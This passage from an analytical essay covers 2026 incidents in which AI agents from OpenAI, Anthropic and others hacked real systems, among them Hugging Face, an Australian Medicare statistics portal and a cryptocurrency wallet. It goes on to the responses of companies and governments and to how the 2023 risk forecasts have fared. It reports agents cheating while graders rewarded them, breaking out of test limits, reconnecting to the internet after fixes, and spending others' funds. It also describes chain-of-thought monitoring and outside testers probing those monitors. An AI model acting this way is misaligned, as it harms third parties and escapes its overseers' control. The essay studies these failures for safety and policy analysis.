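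The website case shows how a mistake in training can hide a problem. OpenAI uses other AI models to grade its agents' work, and the grader did not consistently mark this agent down. In the most recent case, from October 6, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as explaining that if the grader misses the cheating, it still rewards the agent, which makes the agent more likely to cheat next time.

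The dates are weak evidence about whether agents are behaving better. Incidents may have become rarer after June because OpenAI cut its agents off from the live internet, or the company may have searched the records from May and June most thoroughly. The published cases are also extremely rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and 19 cases in even one billion runs would be about one in 53 million. But a company that runs its agents billions of times can expect such cases regularly.

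### A Medicare portal in Australia

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes statistics. On June 19, Australian time, it hacked the site and took both public and non-public data without anyone in Australia noticing.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after 54 days. It told the victim 29 days later, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived before dawn on September 10. Staff found it about 36 hours later in a routine sweep of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached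 the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. As with the hospitals' $340, the damage was trivial but the event was alarming, so the response depended heavily on whether the person who opened the message understood it.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a later report by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to consider the policy implications of an accidental attack by an AI. But OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office heard of the breach.

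### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led its competitors to search their own records. Anthropic started two days later, on July 23 (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). A week after that, it disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity tests. One of its Claude models got into a company's database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

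The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave them access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) doesn't fully excuse the models on these grounds. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

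Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then read. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. How reassuring this is depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models, which it may do poorly if it shares their faults.

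Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and doing harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says the company had already described both tendencies in its published documents about the models. Anthropic had therefore noticed the problem and understood it fairly well, but had not fixed it. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where it was supposed to have internet access, so a wrongly configured test can't explain everything either.

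Meta said in August that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

The table compares the delays in four cases for which the dates are known.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days to tell Hugging Face, 10 to tell the public |
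| Medicare portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | 83 days to tell Services Australia |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | OpenAI, in September | About 16 weeks to tell the public |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in August | 7–8 months to tell the public |

Only one of the four incidents was disclosed quickly, and that was after the victim had already raised the alarm. In the other three cases, the developer found the incident by searching old records, and it might never have looked without the Hugging Face attack. Airlines similarly improved their procedures after other airlines' accidents.

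### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the test that had led to the attack and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It says it has since added independent layers of security, extended its monitoring to all training and testing, and blocked models from the live internet during both. OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. The delay can't have been very long, because Astra was OpenAI's flagship by mid-October.

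The monitoring relies on the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That alert alone might not have helped, since people got an alarm in June and let the test continue. A more important change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Frances Kelsey's powers did with thalidomide.

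Outsiders have tested some of this. METR announced on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities". OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in, since it is better for testers to find such holes than for an agent to find them. But the monitoring OpenAI now depends on still had holes three months after the earlier attack.

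Two days earlier METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

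The companies made nearly all these changes voluntarily. They acted within weeks, but could drop a costly precaution just as quickly if a competitor got ahead.

### What governments did

Australia has gone furthest in response to a particular incident. By the end of September it had ordered government departments to review their outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. On November 10, two months after OpenAI's email, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that neglect mandatory protections, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations, including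 one to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm.

Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor but said it "can't be allowed to happen again". So a government can treat a nearly harmless event as a serious warning, which pessimists have often doubted. Embarrassment may have helped, because the government was the target and the company hadn't told it about the breach for months.

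These are still plans, and Australia expects to legislate in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that the government had not yet said how large the penalties would be. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations ask officials to consider mandatory reporting but create no duty to report and set no starting date. It is also unclear whether the breach was illegal under existing Australian law.

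Elsewhere, some binding rules predated the incidents. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's Raise Act, signed in December 2025, requires such reports within 72 hours but isn't due to take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026.

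These laws were written mainly for disasters and for products, so they fit the 2026 incidents badly. Those incidents were the first real warnings, and they were small events inside laboratories. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hacking of a statistics website would probably not qualify. The European rules apply to models that companies put on the market, but an internal research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

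The US federal government has been inconsistent about AI risk. On September 14 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In mid-November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The same government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models earlier in the year, so a lack of legal power isn't the only obstacle to federal action.

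International efforts have so far produced talks and promises. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's agents broke into the other's systems, but it doesn't oblige either country to make its agents safer. On November 9 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Governments and companies had made similar voluntary promises at summits in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024.

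| Measure | Date | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Binding, but written before the incidents |
| EU AI Act, powers to fine developers of general-purpose models | From August 2026 | Binding, but written before the incidents |
| New York's Raise Act | Due in January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | August 2026 | Binding, but only seeks information |
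| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Agreement to communicate |
| US task force | October 2026 | Announced, without new duties for developers |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Voluntary |
| Australian regulator | Announced November 2026 | Legislation expected in 2027 |

All the laws in this table that bind developers predate the summer of 2026, and none of the measures announced since then yet requires developers to make their models safer. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, there was still no new safety law anywhere in the world. That isn't slow by historical standards. Congress took about 26 months to create an aviation agency after the Grand Canyon collision, and international limits on CFCs took effect nearly four years after scientists reported the loss of ozone over the Antarctic.

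### Lawsuits, resignations and public opinion

State prosecutors acted faster than legislators. About five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the attack, Axios reports, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can bring out facts a company would rather keep private, though it can't make an agent safer.

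Some AI companies face private lawsuits both over their leaders' support for a slowdown and over continuing to develop more advanced models. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, nonprofit organisations including Public Citizen sued several of the same companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. Neither case is likely to reach a final ruling soon, so their main effect for now may be on how freely the companies discuss safety with each other.

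Some employees left the leading AI companies and criticized them. In September, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, and he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8, Bengio urged people who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

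Resignations can make a danger easier for the public to see, but they also remove people who might have objected the next time there was a warning. Which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders with legal powers act on what the departing employees say, and so far few have.

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October. This gives politicians a reason to act, but people can hold that opinion because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Legislators also can't learn from it which rule would have stopped an agent from breaking into Hugging Face.

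### Whether correction is working

On the optimistic reading, these months went roughly as Shah predicted in 2019, with small failures coming first. One disclosure led to others, companies changed their practices within weeks, and a government decided to regulate after an incident that hurt nobody. Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" to the world.

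Disclosure may also be getting faster. OpenAI disclosed the October 6 incident within ten days, whereas most of the June cases took months. But some of the apparent improvement arises because a list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if somebody found it almost at once. Any that OpenAI discovers in January will be missing from it. To know whether the delays have shrunk, people will have to review the autumn's incidents again in mid-2027.

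On the pessimistic reading, AI systems are improving faster than people are learning to control them. OpenAI had warnings in May and June but didn't understand them, and its July repair lasted about two days. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for pausing internal use of a misbehaving model and describing the problem in detail, but complained that "we have become numb to all this". He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment causes practical trouble for a product.

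Both readings fit the companies' behaviour, because the companies have mostly corrected what went wrong last time. OpenAI cut off internet access because agents had used it to get out. This will prevent many repeats of the incident, but it does less about an agent's willingness to break rules to finish a task, which Anthropic had documented before its own incidents and which OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded. Both companies say they are also changing their training, but it is too early to tell how well that works.

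The problem with legislation is that models advance before it passes. The wallet incident in June involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which OpenAI had replaced as its flagship with GPT-6 Astra by October. An Australian law passed in 2027 will therefore apply to systems at least one generation more advanced than the one that prompted it. This matters less if the law imposes general duties, such as reporting incidents and allowing inspections, than if it lists particular precautions.

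Much of the evidence about these incidents came from the agents' written reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

METR's review of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on which of the two readings is right. Its finding means that the current risk, *D* × (1 − *c*), is low mainly because *D* is low rather than because *c* is high. If that is also true of other companies' models, the lack of a disaster in 2026 is weak evidence that correction works, and the risk will rise as models become more capable unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

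## How the 2023 forecasts have fared so far

Participants in the 2023 study predicted what governments, companies and AI systems would do by 2030, and about half of that time has passed. It is too early to score most of their answers, but on several questions one group already looks closer than the other. The table gives the median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues reported, using the hour-long version of a question where one existed.

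| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Early December 2026 | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Not yet; testing is voluntary | Skeptics |
| US implements at least 5 of 12 listed policies | 36% | 50% | Unclear, probably fewer than five | Concerned, slightly |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | No sign of one | Almost equal |
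| International AI safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | Talks only | Skeptics, slightly |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | No such finding, but some related behaviour | Too early to say |
| Developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Probably happened in July 2026 | Concerned |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | Far from happening | Skeptics, slightly |
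| Two escalating AI disasters | 5% | 0.25% | Neither has happened | Skeptics, slightly |

### Testing, treaties and other rules

The groups disagreed most about testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Companies can refuse, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

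That could change before 2030. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports they plan a bill requiring independent experts to test leading models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, had already proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach the rules to a bill Congress has to pass every year, or wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029.

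The lack of a testing rule so far is only moderate evidence against the concerned group's 80% forecast. If such a rule were equally likely to arrive in any month, a forecaster who started at 80% should now be at about 55%, and one who started at 10% should be at about 5%.

The question about 12 policies is harder to judge. Muehlhauser's list includes licences for developing the most advanced models, mandatory testing, incident reporting and clearer liability for harm. Members of Congress proposed or promised versions of all four in 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would go further and let the government block unsafe models, though it would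 also override state AI laws. None of these proposals is law yet. Muehlhauser's list also includes milder steps, such as funding safety research, for which a generous judge might already give the government some credit. The study's organisers planned to let a panel of forecasters settle disputes, with each group recommending half the panel.

A pause looks as unlikely as both groups thought. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on advanced systems. But even a complete halt in the United States would not count as a pause, because the question requires an enforced international agreement. Similarly, an international safety body would count only if it had a budget of at least $20 million and checked that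 its members followed its standards. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September is far from meeting these conditions.

### Disasters, investment and a model switched off

Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November election. AsiaOne attributes this partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts that spending on AI would pay off. That spending has not fallen. Figures that Fortune reported in October imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. The 2023 question uses a different measure of investment, but investment would have to collapse to reach a quarter of its 2021 level.

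The fall in share prices doesn't count towards the question about escalating disasters either, because the organisers excluded losses in companies' market value. The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage in any three-day period.

Those incidents matter more for the question about replicating, acquiring resources and evading shutdown. There seems to be no published finding that a model can do all three. But OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company fixed its server and resumed testing, and another agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. These events make the skeptics' 1% look too low. The concerned group's 25% may still be too high, since escaping a badly secured test is much easier than surviving a determined attempt to switch the system off.

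The answer to the question about disabling a system is probably already yes. Power-seeking that counts includes hacking and getting around the developer's restrictions, and OpenAI's research model did both before the company stopped all training and use of it on July 25. A strict judge could demand proof that the model had cost at least $10 million, or argue that a company can stop using a model without disabling it. If neither objection holds, the concerned group's forecast was closer, though that group also thought a yes was unlikely.

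### Who would win if the questions closed today

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If all eight questions closed today and only the one about the disabled system resolved yes, the skeptics' median forecasts would score 0.15 and the concerned group's would score 0.18.

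The skeptics' small lead depends entirely on the question about testing. If the US required testing before the deadline and nothing else changed, the concerned group would lead, with a score of 0.10 against the skeptics' 0.25. OpenAI's decision to disable a system matters nearly as much. If it didn't count, the skeptics' lead would grow, with a score of 0.04 against the concerned group's 0.13. An early score also favours whoever gave low probabilities, because events that need several years haven't had time to happen.

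The skeptics' lead also gives little reason to trust society to respond. They are ahead because they doubted that the US government would require testing, and so far it hasn't. If their low risk estimates had depended on such rules, the lack of them would be a reason to worry more. The concerned group expected the government to act sooner than it has, but had said that a testing requirement would not change its median risk estimate.

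### AI progress surprised both sides

The 2022 tournament's results are firmer because some of its questions have closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities that, according to the institute, each group had given to four of the results.

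| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

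The pattern was different for the 2023 study's question about mathematics, which was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years.

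In 2023, the concerned group also gave a 33% chance that AI would predict events better than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, while the skeptics gave 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that AI will match the best human forecasters within about six months, and reports that a few top superforecasters are no longer sure they could beat it.

### Less time for the same institutions

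Underestimating AI progress matters because faster progress leaves society less time to correct course. Ben, in the earlier example, estimated the risk at only 3.6% because he gave fast progress a 10% chance. If he raises that chance to 50% because of the results above, his risk estimate rises to 10%, even though his opinion of governments and companies hasn't changed.

A skeptic who made Ben's mistake should therefore be more worried now. How much more depends on whether the skeptic was relying on extra time. Someone who thinks AI will rarely have the goal of harming people, or that killing everyone is nearly impossible, has less reason to change their estimate after an AI solves a hard math problem. In the 2023 study, the skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one of the listed problems and 0.10% if it didn't.

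The forecasting errors also don't show who was right about institutions. The 38 tournament questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, but not how governments or companies would respond to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

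Less reassuringly, individual superforecasters and experts in the tournament failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events. So far, assuming no change would also have worked well for the 2023 questions about new rules and treaties, but it would have failed badly for the AI benchmarks. If institutions keep moving slowly while AI moves fast, delays in responding that were tolerable for earlier technologies will be more dangerous for AI.

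### Changes of mind since 2023

Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Their median date for AI that reliably completes software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

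These are changes of mind about AI's importance and abilities, and a person could expect AI to be more important and more capable without thinking it more dangerous. Published reasons for changing a forecast also tend to be technical. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, says its forecasters have slightly shorter timelines and now rely on a better model and more evidence about AI's usefulness. It is much harder to find anyone who published a new estimate of catastrophic risk in 2025 or 2026 and gave society's response as the main reason. Kapoor and Narayanan come close. They admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but they attached no probability to this.

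Some participants in the 2023 study changed their estimates because of how they expected society to respond, and events have partly tested their reasons. One concerned participant halved a 60% estimate partly because a slowdown in research seemed more likely, but no coordinated slowdown has happened. Another expected useful regulation in both the European Union and the United States. The EU has binding rules, whose effect is still unclear, but the US has no comparable federal law. A third thought relevant people were taking the risk more seriously. This reason is the best supported of the three, given how much attention AI safety received in 2026.

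Like some of the concerned group, the skeptic who went from 3% to 2% expected too much from regulation. This skeptic thought it would restrict open-source AI and nearly halt progress, but in July 2026 Hugging Face could still download a capable open model to investigate the attack on its servers. Three of these four people expected more from governments than governments have delivered, so they now have a reason to raise their estimates again.

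There seems to be no published follow-up showing whether the participants changed their forecasts. One would be easy to interpret, because they said in 2023 what they would forecast if a developer disabled a system after it sought power. The concerned group's median would be 30% and the skeptics' 0.20%. If OpenAI's decision in July counts as such a case and the participants have kept to those answers, both groups are now more worried than they were at the end of the study, and the concerned group's median is still 150 times the skeptics'.
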